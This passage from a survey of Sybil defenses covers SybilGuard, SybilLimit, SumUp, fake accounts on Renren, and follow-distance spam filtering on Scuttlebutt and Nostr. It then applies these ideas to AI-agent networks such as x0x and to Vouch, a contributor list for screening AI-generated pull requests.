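A metric can predict trust well on Epinions and still let in any number of fakes. In the mid-2000s, researchers working on peer-to-peer networks studied how many fakes can get in for each mistake that honest members make. They started from the premise that, however many fakes there are, only a few links, called attack edges, connect them to honest members.

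An honest member could look for that cut directly, but would need a map of the whole network and have to verify every link on it. Even with the map, no fast way is known to find the cut that separates the most members with the fewest links. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) uses random walks instead. Links in its network are mutual, and each represents strong trust, such as trust between colleagues or relatives.

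The approach rests on two assumptions, which Lesniewski-Laas and Kaashoek (2009) state in *Whanaungatanga*. The first is that only a sparse cut, made up of relatively few links called attack edges, connects the honest members to the fakes. The second, the fast-mixing assumption, is that no sparse cut divides the honest members from one another. In a fast-mixing network of n members, a random walk is about equally likely to be crossing any link after a number of steps proportional to log n, wherever it started. A walk that starts at an honest member will usually stay among honest members for that long, because it is unlikely to cross an attack edge.

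### SybilGuard's long routes

SybilGuard replaces ordinary random walks with random routes. Each member creates a single, fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so a route that arrives over a given link always leaves over the same partner link. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on, and any route can be traced backwards.

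Agent A would check a stranger as follows:

1. A and the stranger each send routes of a fixed length w along all their links.
2. The stranger registers its public key with every member on its routes.
3. A looks for a member that lies on one of its own routes and on one of the stranger's, and asks that member whether the stranger has registered there.
4. A accepts the stranger if most of A's routes find such a member.

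Two honest members will probably pass this test, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. In a network of n members, two routes are likely to have a member in common if each visits about √n random members. Each route needs about √n × log n steps to do this, or roughly 1,900 in a simulated network of a million.

As long as A's route stays among honest members, a fake's route can meet it only by crossing an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge there and differ only in how many steps they have left. At most w different routes can come out of one attack edge, and each has room for one key, so A accepts at most w fakes per attack edge.

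In a simulation with 2,500 attack edges, honest members accepted one another 99.8% of the time. About 0.2% of honest members had no protection, mostly because they had several attack edges of their own. But a limit of 1,900 fakes per attack edge is weak, because with about 500 attack edges the fakes could outnumber a million honest members.

### SybilLimit's short routes

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) reduced the limit by replacing a few long routes with thousands of short ones. Each member sends out r routes of only about log n steps, each using a new set of random tables. A member registers its key only at the last link of each route, called the tail. A member accepts a stranger if they share a tail where the stranger has registered its key.

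If the honest part of the network has m links, it has 2m possible tails, because a route can cross each link in either direction. Two honest members with r random tails each will share r²/(2m) tails on average. In a simulated network of a million members and about 10.9 million links, r was 10,000, so two honest members would share about 4.6 tails on average and rarely have none in common.

The attacker is more restricted. In each set of tables, one attack edge gives it at most w tails among the honest members, because its routes merge as before. With g attack edges and r sets of tables, it has at most r × g × w such tails. The expected number of matches with A's own tails is then at most

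r × (r × g × w) / 2m

SybilLimit sets r in proportion to √m, which makes r²/m a constant. The remaining factors are g and w, and w is about log n, so the number of accepted fakes per attack edge is of order log n. That number only doubles when a network grows from a thousand members to a million.

A few of A's routes still cross an attack edge. The attacker controls where these routes end and could use them to match any number of fakes. A therefore counts how many members each of its tails has admitted, and rejects a stranger if accepting it would raise a tail's count far above the average (about four times the average, in the tests).

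In the simulated network, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for SybilGuard. Against SybilLimit, an attacker would need almost 100,000 attack edges for its fakes to outnumber the honest members. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on mixing alone can do much better. If an attacker attaches a small group of fakes to each attack edge, the enlarged network still mixes as fast as an honest network of that size, so the method cannot tell the fakes from honest members.

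The SybilLimit paper then tested the fast-mixing assumption on three real networks. Routes of 10 steps were enough on the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and 15 on DBLP, where links join coauthors. SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge on the first two networks and about 20 on DBLP.

The SybilLimit paper removed everyone with fewer than five links before running its tests, and random walks have the most trouble reaching poorly connected people. On YouTube and Flickr, the same step would have removed more than half the users. The results therefore provide little evidence of how SybilLimit treats newcomers and people with few contacts.

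### SumUp: counting votes

Many systems need a count of the honest people who support something, but not a list of who is honest. Tran, Min and colleagues designed SumUp, described in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, for sites where users vote on news stories or videos. Like Advogato, it uses maximum flow. One trusted member, the collector, gathers the votes, and each vote uses up one unit of capacity on every link along its path from the voter to the collector.

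If every link had a capacity of 1, each attack edge could pass only one bogus vote, but a collector with two links could receive only two votes in total. SumUp therefore raises capacities near the collector, as Levien and Aiken did near the source.

The collector divides a number of tickets evenly among its links. Each member that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to members one step further out. Beyond the collector's own links, a link's capacity is 1 plus the number of tickets it carried. The tickets soon run out, and past that point every link has a capacity of 1.

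Suppose A collects votes on T in the example graph, and all twenty fakes vote for it. If A hands out two tickets, B and C each keep one, and the link from C to M has a capacity of 1, so only one of the twenty votes counts. If A hands out six, C receives three and passes two to M, which gives the link a capacity of 3, so three of the votes count. An attacker close to the collector benefits when the collector hands out more tickets.

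SumUp should therefore use no more tickets than necessary. It starts with 100 and doubles the number whenever the votes collected exceed half of it. This works because few people vote on any one item. Even among popular stories on the news site Digg, 99% had fewer than 4,000 votes, or about 1% of active users. In tests on YouTube, Flickr and a synthetic network, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when under 1% of honest users voted, and an average of about one bogus vote per attack edge.

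Tran and colleagues compare this with 10 to 30 bogus votes per attack edge for SybilLimit in a system of a million users. In their test on a YouTube network of 446,000 users, SybilLimit let through 30 bogus votes per attack edge, while SumUp let through about one as long as fewer than 10% of honest users voted.

SybilLimit gives each member a lasting set of accepted strangers, and members need to know only their own neighbours. SumUp, by contrast, needs the whole graph and recalculates which votes to count for each item, so an attacker with 100 attack edges can cast about 100 bogus votes on every item. Those votes would hardly matter for a story with 4,000 honest votes, but they would far outnumber the honest votes for a little-known translator who has only five.

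The limit of one vote is also only an average over collectors. In one test, one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, and the attacker cast 800 bogus votes against 400 honest voters.

SumUp uses feedback to limit bogus votes. When the collector marks a vote as bogus, SumUp penalises every link on that vote's path, and those links get fewer tickets next time. Penalising only the fake account would achieve nothing, since the attacker can make another. One round of feedback reduced the 800 votes to 97. After 22 rounds, SumUp had cut off every attack edge while still collecting more than 80% of honest votes. But the collector has to recognise bogus votes, which is easier when they endorse a virus than when they endorse a subtly wrong translation.

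Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's real votes, with the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as collector. For about 800 popular stories, it collected less than half of the votes. The researchers inspected 30 of these stories by hand and found signs of an attack in 15, such as many voters who had registered on the day the story appeared. In five suspicious stories, one voter had links to about 30 other accounts, all created that day and with similar names. For the other 15 stories, SumUp may have missed honest votes. Most of the missing votes came from accounts outside the connected core of the network, where an honest newcomer whom nobody follows looks the same as a fake.

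### Honest people outside the main group

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer all implicitly rank all members from the point of view of a trusted one. Each scheme has settings that make it stricter or more lenient. As the settings loosen, members join the accepted group one after another and none drop out, so the order in which they join gives the ranking.

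Viswanath and colleagues ran the four schemes on a network of two honest communities of 256 members each, with few links between the communities. The schemes ordered members differently within each community, but all four ranked almost everyone in the trusted member's community above everyone in the other. Results were similar on two real networks. They concluded that all four schemes find the community around the trusted member, and an ordinary community-detection algorithm worked about as well.

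This is harmless if all honest members form one community, but many real networks consist of several. A further experiment used an honest network of 512 members with 256 fakes attached. The honest network was rewired step by step into two separate communities, without changing how many contacts each member had. As the communities became more distinct, the schemes' ability to rank honest members above fakes fell almost to chance. Across eight real networks, the correlation between the strength of the communities and the accuracy of the schemes was −0.81.

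Honest people in small or remote groups therefore look like fakes. If ten translators of a rare language all know one another but only one knows anyone outside the group, they have the same shape in the graph as ten fakes behind one attack edge. Any setting strict enough to shut out the fakes also shuts out the translators.

Attackers can exploit this too. Viswanath and colleagues tested the schemes on a Facebook network of graduate students. When the fakes had the same number of links but placed them close to the trusted member, all the schemes ranked fakes above honest members. SybilLimit's guarantee covers most honest members but not all, and an attacker that knows whom it wants to deceive can concentrate on those the guarantee doesn't cover.

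These experiments are consistent with the proven limits. In the test of community strength on the same Facebook network, about 130 fakes had about 165 links to honest students, so even a rule that allowed one fake per attack edge could have admitted them all. The experiments show that the limits are too loose to protect a small network and that the assumption behind them fails in many real networks.

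One remedy is to start from known honest members in several communities, which would help the translators if one of them were among those members. Another is to stop looking for fakes and limit what anyone can gain by having them. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, a later paper by Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, calls these two approaches Sybil detection and Sybil tolerance. SumUp is an example of Sybil tolerance, so it never has to decide whether the ten translators are real, though it may count only one of their votes.

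### Real fakes on Renren

The tests so far used simulated fakes, except for the run on Digg's votes. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied 667,723 fake accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had caught and banned. Most existed to send advertising, so they needed friends among ordinary users.

Ordinary users accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. At that rate, an attacker has to send about 385 requests to get 100 attack edges, and software can send them. The fakes typically used photographs of attractive young people and approached popular users, who tend to be less careful about whom they accept.

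Most fakes had no links to other fakes (Yang and colleagues put the share at 80% in one place and at over 70% in another). The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 to ordinary users. The links inside the group seem to have been mostly accidental. They appeared at random points in each fake's history, probably because the attackers' software looked for popular users and sometimes picked another fake that had become popular.

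Yang and colleagues conclude that schemes of this kind could not have found these accounts, because the accounts did not form tight clusters. But SybilLimit's proof requires scarce attack edges, not clustered fakes, and each fake in the largest group had about 155 attack edges. At ten fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit could have let in 98 million fakes through that group's links, far more than the attackers created.

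The sample may exaggerate how well fakes blend in. Renren caught them largely through spam, complaints and bursts of friend requests, so accounts that approached many strangers were the most likely to be included. The attackers also had no reason to build clusters, since there is no sign that Renren ranked accounts by their position in the graph. Even allowing for both points, attack edges were not scarce on Renren.

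Renren friendships were arguably never the kind of link that SybilGuard was designed for. A network of close relationships would make attack edges harder to get, but it would probably mix more slowly. *Keep your friends close* reports that networks built on co-authorship or intensive interaction mix more slowly than those with less meaningful links, such as Facebook. The assumptions that attack edges are hard to get and that the network mixes well are therefore in tension, because honest people tend to form separate groups when links are hard to get, and an attacker can often get links easily in a network that mixes well.

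Behaviour did reveal fake accounts on Renren. Yang and colleagues flagged accounts that sent many friend requests, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had friends who mostly did not know one another. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 normal users, this rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. Renren began using a version of it in August 2010 and banned nearly 100,000 accounts with it over the next six months.

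### Agents that accept every connection

These studies concern people, but the effort needed to form a link matters just as much among AI agents. SybilGuard deliberately makes links hard to form. Two friends agree on a secret key outside the system, for example by telephone, and each member keeps to a small number of links, such as 30. An agent that connects with anyone who sends a well-formed request removes that difficulty. It behaves like the fake accounts on Renren, 80% of which accepted every request they received.

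SybilLimit could not protect such agents. Its guarantee holds only while there are few attack edges compared with honest members, and here the attacker could gain a new attack edge with every request it sent. Capping the number of links would not help much either. If an agent accepts whoever asks first, an attacker can fill all 30 places before an honest agent applies.

A request that deceives one agent will probably deceive others that run the same model, so a single trick could produce thousands of attack edges. The limits on fakes per attack edge are useful only if each new edge takes separate effort.

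Agents could avoid much of this by separating connections from endorsements. An agent might exchange messages with anybody but endorse another agent only after checking that agent's work on a paid job, or with its own owner's approval. This graph would be sparser and would probably mix more slowly, so A would need trust roots in several parts of it to avoid shutting out honest agents elsewhere.

Automatic acceptance would also remove Renren's most useful evidence, the gap between acceptance rates of 26% and 79%. That gap existed because ordinary users turned down most of the strangers who approached them. If agents accept every request, fakes and honest agents will have the same acceptance rate.

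## Secure Scuttlebutt and Nostr: filtering content by distance in the graph

SybilLimit tries to determine which strangers are real, and SumUp tries to determine how many of their votes to count. Secure Scuttlebutt and Nostr, two social networks with no central moderator, use their graphs more modestly, to choose whose posts a computer should store, pass on or show. Secure Scuttlebutt started in 2014 and had about 10,000 users by 2019. Nostr began as a revision of it, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024). On both networks the endorsement is a follow, and the software counts the steps from its user to the author of a post.

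### How posts travel on Scuttlebutt

Scuttlebutt users' computers pass messages to one another whenever they connect, a method known as gossip. The simplest kind copies everything. Kermarrec, Lavoie and Tschudin (2020), in *Gossiping with Append-Only Logs in Secure-Scuttlebutt*, explain that this suits only small groups whose members trust one another, because a log of spam on one computer would eventually reach all the others. A user who deleted it would get it back at a later connection.

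Scuttlebutt leaves the choice to the receiver. Each user has a key pair and a log, which is a numbered series of signed messages. Only the holder of the private key can add to the log, and each message includes a hash of the one before, so a computer that passes the log on cannot alter it unnoticed. Follows and blocks are also messages in the log. Tarr, Lavoie and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Scuttlebutt*, describe a program that reads them and works out which logs to copy. When two computers connect:

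1. Each lists the people its owner follows and the people they follow.
2. Each makes room for any log on its list that it lacks, and deletes the logs of blocked accounts.
3. They compare how much they hold of each log that both want, and send each other the missing messages.

The two computers connect even if their owners do not follow each other, in case one is storing new messages from somebody the other's owner follows.

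If each endorsement in the example graph is a follow, A's computer copies the logs of B, C, D and M. The fakes are three steps away and T is four, so A's computer never requests their messages, however many they write. The posts of an account that nobody follows stay on its own computer.

The two-step limit also reduces the damage from some mistakes. C follows one bad account, M, so A's computer copies one bad log. But if A followed M directly, M could follow any number of fake accounts, and A's computer would copy all their logs.

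Users can change the limit. Daan Patchwork, a Scuttlebutt user, remarked that a setting of seven steps would copy practically everything a computer could reach. Even two steps can reach much of a small network. Kermarrec and colleagues report that most participants follow up to a few hundred logs. If A followed 200 people who each followed 200 others, the list could in principle hold 40,000 accounts, several times the number of users, although overlap would make it much shorter. Scuttlebutt's *Getting Started* explains that the software downloads the more distant people's posts but leaves them out of most screens.

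Kermarrec and colleagues say the design resists spam and Sybils because each fake account needs a follower, and gaining followers on Scuttlebutt requires a steady supply of interesting posts. They also expect users to eventually notice any cluster of accounts with few links to the rest of the network, and to block the accounts that connect the two. They base both arguments on the design and on knowledge of the community, without an experiment. The first argument is weaker now that language models can write interesting posts.

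### How blocks travel

A block is public by default, so it also affects people who follow the blocker. *ssb friends*, the documentation of the program that chooses which logs to copy, gives the rules. For A and M they work out as follows:

| Who follows or blocks M | What A's computer does |
|---|---|
| C follows M | Copies M's log |
| B blocks M, and nobody A follows is following M | Does not copy M's log |
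| C follows M, and B blocks M | Copies M's log but ignores M's follows |
| A blocks M | Does not copy M's log, whatever B and C do |

The program counts a follow as +1 and a block as −1. M is then at distance +2 through C and −2 through B, and when the two are the same size, the follow wins. Kermarrec and colleagues explain that this keeps controversial people discoverable. A block by A itself puts M at −1, which is closer, so it beats C's follow.

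The rule in the third row also protects A against what the documentation calls "sybil swarms". At the default limit, the fakes are out of range. If A had raised its limit to four steps, C's mistake would normally bring in all twenty fakes and T. One block by B would keep them out, though M's own posts would still arrive.

These rules resemble the one-step distrust that predicted best on Epinions, in that A listens to B's warning because A follows B. A block affects the blocked account less, since M can still get A's public posts from anyone who holds A's log and has not blocked M. Scuttlebutt's guide also describes ignoring, a private alternative that hides an account from one user without warning anyone else.

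### What a follow says about an account

*Using Trust in Open Networks*, an essay in the Scuttlebutt handbook, describes following as Scuttlebutt's basic policy for controlling spam, but warns against reading too much into a follow. PageRank treats a link between web pages as a recommendation that carries over to further pages. According to the essay, trust between agents is "not always transitive", and distrust never is. A program that treats either as always transitive will draw wrong conclusions.

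Scuttlebutt extends each follow by one step. The extra step mainly determines what a computer stores, so an error wastes some disk space, although the step may look like the mistake the handbook warns against. Extending follows this way is riskier when software uses them to decide whose replies a person sees, and riskier still if an agent uses them to decide whom to hire.

Kermarrec and colleagues point out that interest and trust involve opposite flows of data. A user follows someone to receive their data, but trusts someone, in their sense, by letting the user's own data go out. People also follow rivals and politicians they dislike. On Nostr, the developer mikedilger (2024) counted the two-step paths to each account, and one widely followed user scored over 100. But mikedilger knew that this user had different views on moderation, so the high score was no reason to adopt the user's reports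 about others.

If A finds T within two steps, A learns that somebody it follows chose to receive T's posts. This is some evidence about the posts, because a person who follows a spammer has to look at the spam and so has a reason to unfollow. It is hardly any evidence about T's translations, which the follower may never have seen. The filter measures connection, which indicates the quality of posts only while followers read what they receive and act on it. A program that follows automatically and never reads its feed has no reason to correct a mistaken follow.

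The handbook suggests some ways to go further. Users could authorise particular friends to follow more accounts on their behalf, much like the trust signatures in OpenPGP. *TrustNet*, a software component, replaces follows with explicit statements of trust in a named area. It computes trust from one user's position and discards statements by anyone that user distrusts. This removes the ambiguity of a follow, but users have to make the statements.

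### Follow graphs on Nostr

Nostr replaces Scuttlebutt's logs with individual signed messages, which users publish to servers called relays. Relays don't pass messages to one another. Anyone can run a relay and decide what it accepts, and users can switch relays if one refuses them.

Nostr's creator, fiatjaf, argues in *The only solution to Nostr spam* that the main feed has no spam problem, because it shows only posts from accounts the reader follows or relays the reader has picked. Spam gets in through replies and mentions, which strangers can send to anyone. Nostr's filters therefore have to separate spammers from other strangers. They use follow lists, which every user publishes as a signed message, according to nostrcg's *Social Graph*.

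A client, the program a person reads with, can apply such a filter itself. According to OpenSats' *Web of Trust*, the client reads the follow lists of the people its user follows, scores other accounts by how close they are to the user, and hides or demotes posts from accounts that aren't close enough. Two people who read the same relays can therefore see different replies. Clients such as Amethyst, Damus and Coracle include such filters.

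A relay can also refuse the posts. bitvora's *WoT Relay* stores posts by the people its owner follows and by those they follow, and recalculates the list every 24 hours. In its sample settings, an account needs at least three followers to qualify. Like a rule requiring two endorsers, this would exclude both M and D in the example graph. The relay applies its owner's view of the graph to everyone who uses it, so other readers' trust root is someone they may not follow.

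Other services compute the scores and let clients fetch them. Vertex calculates personalized PageRank over the follow graph and signs its results. Relatr combines distance in the graph with checks on an account's profile, and each copy of Relatr measures distance from one chosen account. Clients of these services don't have to analyse the whole graph, but the scores their readers rely on depend on somebody's choice of starting point.

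### Simulated spam in Hearsay

Neither network seems to have published field data on how much spam its filters remove or how many honest newcomers they exclude. *Hearsay* (Steenbergen, 2012), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closest to a measurement. It simulates phones that exchange messages when their owners pass each other, as might happen during a disaster or an internet shutdown.

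Hearsay scores every author and sends messages from the highest-scoring authors first, since two phones may be in range only briefly. The scores come from TrustRank, a variant of PageRank. TrustRank works like EigenTrust, except that the phone's user is the only pre-trusted peer and each person divides trust equally among their friends. In the simulations, 85% of each person's trust passes to their friends at each step.

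Steenbergen compared three versions. The basic one sorts messages and discards none. "Threshold" drops messages from authors with a score of zero. "Friendship" does the same but still passes on unknown people's statements about whom they trust, so that updates to the graph spread faster.

The main spam test had 50 people walking around one square kilometre and a single spammer with five friends. Half of all messages were spam. Users who had received spam had a 0.1% chance per second of blocking the spammer, so blocking took about 17 minutes on average. With plain gossip, the share of good messages on people's phones quickly fell to 50%, as expected when phones pass on everything. With Hearsay, it fell and then recovered as users withdrew their trust and word of this spread. Threshold limited spam best. In a related test, its share of good messages stayed around 96% but did not improve further,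 because people still received spam directly whenever the spammer walked past.

The spammer had five careless friends, 10% of the users, but it still "infected" half the network, meaning that half the phones held its messages and were willing to forward them. This count includes phones that held only the spammer's statements about friendships. A spammer with more friends did more damage at first, but the network also recovered faster because more people could spread the news that they had withdrawn their trust.

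The simulations are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the exact figures. Each result averages only five runs, and in a separate check the results varied widely from run to run even after 500 runs. All versions faced the same sequences of random movements, which makes the comparison fairer. But most tests used random social graphs, which lack the separate communities that caused trouble for SybilLimit and SumUp, and every simulated victim eventually blocked the spammer.

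A threshold of zero is also very lenient. In the example graph, TrustRank gives D and M a score of 0.054 each from A's position. T scores 0.039 because it collects trust from all twenty fakes, while each fake scores 0.002. Hearsay would send T's messages after D's but would not drop them. Scuttlebutt's two-step limit excludes T. Steenbergen suggests a higher threshold as future work and expects it to suppress more spam but slow delivery and reduce coverage.

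### The newcomer's problem

Tarr and colleagues acknowledge that a new Scuttlebutt user can take part effectively only once somebody subscribes to their log. In Hearsay, a friend can vouch for a newcomer, but the statement may take hours to spread, and until then, other phones will probably not forward the newcomer's messages.

Tarr and colleagues describe two remedies. First, computers on the same local network discover each other, so an established user can follow someone in the same room. Second, permanently connected accounts called pubs ("robot friends" in Scuttlebutt's guide) hand out invite codes. When someone uses a code, they and the pub automatically follow each other, which puts every other member of the pub two steps away.

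This works for newcomers because the pub does not vet them, so it should also work for attackers. If A and T both joined a pub that gave a code to anyone who asked, the pub would create an attack edge without anyone being deceived. A's computer would start copying T's log even though no person had endorsed T.

Some Nostr relays limit how much strangers can post. ContextVM's *wotrlay* lets an account publish more as its trust score rises, and accounts below a certain score can publish only ordinary text notes. This lets newcomers post before anyone follows them. But an attacker can multiply the allowance by creating more accounts, so either the allowance has to be very small or accounts have to be hard to create.

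A relay can also filter strangers by their behavior. *StarveSpam* (2025) applies this approach to blockchain networks, where each computer slows down peers that it has directly observed sending spam. In simulations based on a real flood of spam, the method suppressed spam accurately and kept the network open to honest users. It requires no endorsements, so newcomers are not disadvantaged, but it can act only after a spammer starts sending.

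### Closed circles

A filter by distance can also hide established people whom the reader's circle doesn't know. In the earlier example of ten translators of a rare language, only one knows anyone outside the group. If B follows that translator, A's computer copies the translator's posts, but the other nine are three steps away, so A will not hear of them.

Nart, a Nostr user, concedes that such filters can create echo chambers, but points out that users can usually adjust the radius. Going from two steps to three would bring in both the nine translators and the twenty fakes. dcs, who recommends a relay filter of this type, notes that three levels admit thousands of accounts. In Scuttlebutt, one friend's follow outweighs another friend's block, which helps a little because someone who quarrels with one member of the circle does not disappear for everyone else.

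Closed circles do less harm on Nostr when the client applies the filter than when the relay does. A reader can switch off the client's filter and see what it hid. If the relay refused the post, the reader has to find another relay that accepted it, and may never know the post exists.

### One careless, well-connected account

The most damaging mistake is to follow someone who follows almost anybody. Kermarrec and colleagues mention a Scuttlebutt user who decided to follow every other identity by hand. Under the two-step rule, anyone who followed this user would have copied nearly the whole network, except accounts they had blocked themselves.

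Nostr users have the same problem with bots. Accioly, who runs a relay, unfollowed several people because they had begun to follow bots. *algorithmic analysis of my web of trust* plots about 180,000 accounts in another user's web of trust and finds bots among them. One group of bots stood out only when the user compared two trust scores, which suggests that a single score can miss some bots.

Unfollowing a careless person works, but the reader also loses that person's own posts, which may be good. bitvora's relay avoids this by letting its owner list accounts "who follow too many bots". The relay ignores whom those accounts follow, but the owner can keep following them. Requiring several followers also helps. *wisp ios*, a Nostr client, offers a filter that requires at least ten mutual followers, and a spam detector that examines the posts themselves. The follower filter excludes strangers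 with fewer than ten, even if their posts are good.

Accioly proposed borrowing owner trust from PGP. People the relay's owner follows would count as marginally trusted, and a stranger could post only if followed by at least three of them. The owner could also mark someone as fully trusted not to follow spam bots. This would separate interest in a person's posts from confidence in that person's judgement of others (referral trust). But it would also require owners to assign trust levels, which few PGP users were willing to do.

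Pyramid, a relay written by fiatjaf, makes members responsible for the accounts they let in. According to OpenSats, each member can invite a fixed number of others and is also responsible for everyone those people go on to invite, and the administrator can remove a member's whole branch at once. If C invited M and M invited the fakes, the administrator would do better to remove M's branch than C's, because removing C's would also remove any honest members C had invited.

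To do so, the administrator has to know where the spammers entered the graph. Steenbergen describes a group in which only one account sends spam, while the others behave well and pass trust to it. When users block the spamming account, the group replaces it with a new identity. Steenbergen suggests labelling each message with the contact through whom it arrived, for example "You received this message via Alice". In the example graph, A could use this label to trace T's spam back to C, who could then unfollow M.

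### x0x: contacts without a shared graph

x0x, a gossip network for AI agents, avoids careless endorsers by leaving out endorsements altogether. In Saorsa Labs' *x0x 0.19.47*, the 2026 documentation of one version, each agent keeps a private list of contacts at four levels: blocked, unknown, known and trusted. New contacts start as unknown unless the user chooses otherwise. The network has no global reputation and no shared trust graph, and the documentation states that it has "No transitive trust".

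When a message arrives, the software checks the sender against the list. The source code of *x0x 0.18.2*, a slightly earlier version, shows that it rejects blocked senders first. It accepts trusted senders, accepts known ones with a flag, and labels the rest unknown. A user can also pin an agent to one machine, and the software then rejects messages sent under that agent's identity from any other machine. None of the follow filters offers this protection against a copied identity.

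Suppose A lists B and C as trusted. A's software never receives C's opinion of M or B's opinion of D. C's mistake about M therefore cannot affect A, but D, M, the fakes and T are all equally unknown to A. If A ignores unknown senders, no honest newcomer can reach it. If A listens to them, it has to judge each of the twenty fakes separately, and blocking one doesn't block the others.

Private lists have the advantage of hiding whom an agent deals with. Nostr's follow lists and the endorsements in *NostrAgent* are public, and Scuttlebutt computers reveal their owners' interests when they request logs.

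Saorsa Labs recommends using the trust levels to decide which agents may trigger important work, and promoting contacts gradually as they prove themselves. Direct messages arrive without a trust level in this version, so an agent should look up the sender before acting on one. The levels suit an agent with a few regular partners, but an agent that often needs to work with strangers would have to find evidence elsewhere. It could, for instance, read B's signed endorsement of D and then decide for itself whether to move D from unknown to known.

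## Vouch: endorsement as a filter for AI-written contributions

x0x gives each agent a private list of contacts. Vouch, a tool for open source software projects, gives a whole project one public list of the people who may send it code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and now develops the terminal program Ghostty, released it in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, describes it as a response to a deluge of worthless AI-generated pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject.

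Hashimoto argues that for more than twenty years, contributors had to understand a project's code before changing it, which kept out many people who were careless or lacked the skill. AI tools removed most of that work for contributors, but maintainers still have to review what they submit. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, who wrote that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

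Ghostty had first tried a milder rule, which required contributors to disclose their use of AI. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, within weeks about half of Ghostty's pull requests carried a disclosure. But a maintainer still had to read a disclosed request to find out whether it was any good.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests, in 76 projects, that maintainers had marked as AI slop. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May 2026, then stayed near that level through July. Two projects received 42% of the total. Because the search relied on titles and labels, it missed pull requests that maintainers closed without comment, and some of the growth may only reflect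 more maintainers using the labels.

The same data suggest why Vouch lists approved people as well as banned ones. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which opened only one. Even if all the projects had shared a blocklist and added each account right after its first request, they could have stopped at most the 712 repeat requests, or 40% of the total.

### The text file and the automatic check

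Each project keeps its list in a text file called VOUCHED.td, with one account per line. A minus sign marks a denounced account, and a reason may follow the name:

```
github:b
github:c
-github:m Submitted AI slop
```

According to Vouch's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), an automatic check runs whenever somebody opens or reopens a pull request. It lets through bots and collaborators with write access, and looks up whether any other account is vouched, denounced or unknown. If the project has switched on automatic closing, the check closes requests from denounced and unknown accounts before a maintainer has to read them.

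A project can instead admit unknown accounts and block only denounced ones. This makes it easier for newcomers to join, but a denounced person can return under a new name. The stricter setting admits a new account only after a maintainer vouches for it.

When a maintainer writes "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment, the software adds the person to the file. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that only people with write access can do this. According to the instructions, the default for comments on issues also includes collaborators who sort incoming reports. In either case, vouched contributors cannot vouch for others, so every chain of endorsement within a project has a single link.

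Getting vouched is meant to be easy. In Hashimoto's own projects, a newcomer opens an issue (a public discussion thread), introduces themselves and describes how they want to contribute. The vouch only lets them submit code, and reviewers still decide what to merge, so the worst result of a mistaken vouch is usually a wasted review.

A language model can write an introduction as easily as a patch, but an introduction still takes the maintainer less time to read. A maintainer who hands the reading to another AI tool may lose this advantage. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that contributors could then fake signs of engagement as easily as they produce the contributions.

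A vouch also reveals less about a patch than it used to. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a known contributor may submit work written largely by AI, while a newcomer may have checked an agent's work by hand. It concludes that maintainers need evidence about each change as well as its contributor.

### Importing another project's list

Vouch can also read other projects' lists. In the launch post, Hashimoto hoped that projects with shared values would form a web of trust, so that vouching for or denouncing someone in one project would have "ripple effects" in others. Contributors would then not have to earn trust again at every project.

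Unlike vouching for a person, importing a list requires referral trust. Maintainers who vouch for B have at least read B's introduction, but if they import C's list, they accept C's judgement of everyone on it, including people C adds later. Christianson and Harbison's objection to transitive trust applies here, since the maintainers agreed to the import but not to each name.

Suppose each agent in the example graph runs a project and lists the agents it endorses. If A uses only its own list, its project admits only B and C. If A also imports their lists, it admits D as well as M, which C endorsed by mistake. If C reads M's list only when a pull request arrives, M's twenty fakes never appear in C's file, and A keeps them out. If C instead copies M's names into its own file, A admits all twenty. A could not tell the copied entries from those C had checked, because the file format has no field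 for where a name came from.

Each project also sets its own standard. One may vouch for anyone who introduces themselves, and another only for people with several merged patches, but both record only the person's name. A stranger needs to be on just one imported list to pass, so a project that imports many lists ends up with a filter about as strict as the most lenient of them. If each of ten projects had an independent 5% chance of vouching for a particular cheat, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

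Denouncements spread the same way, so one maintainer with a grudge could shut a contributor out of many projects. gu-log's *The Father of Terraform Fights Back* (2026) reports Hashimoto's answer that a project's own list overrides the imported ones. This protects someone the project already knows, but a newcomer who is on no local list has to persuade a maintainer that the denouncement was wrong.

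### Vouchbook's single score

Because the lists are public files in a standard format, anyone can collect them. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* presents Vouchbook, a crawler by the developer rosslazer that finds every VOUCHED.td file on GitHub and computes one score for each user. Vouches from projects with more stars from GitHub users count for more. The planned next step was to let Vouch's automatic check use the scores to approve contributors.

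This turns many local judgements into a global reputation, built largely on the opinions of maintainers A has never heard of.

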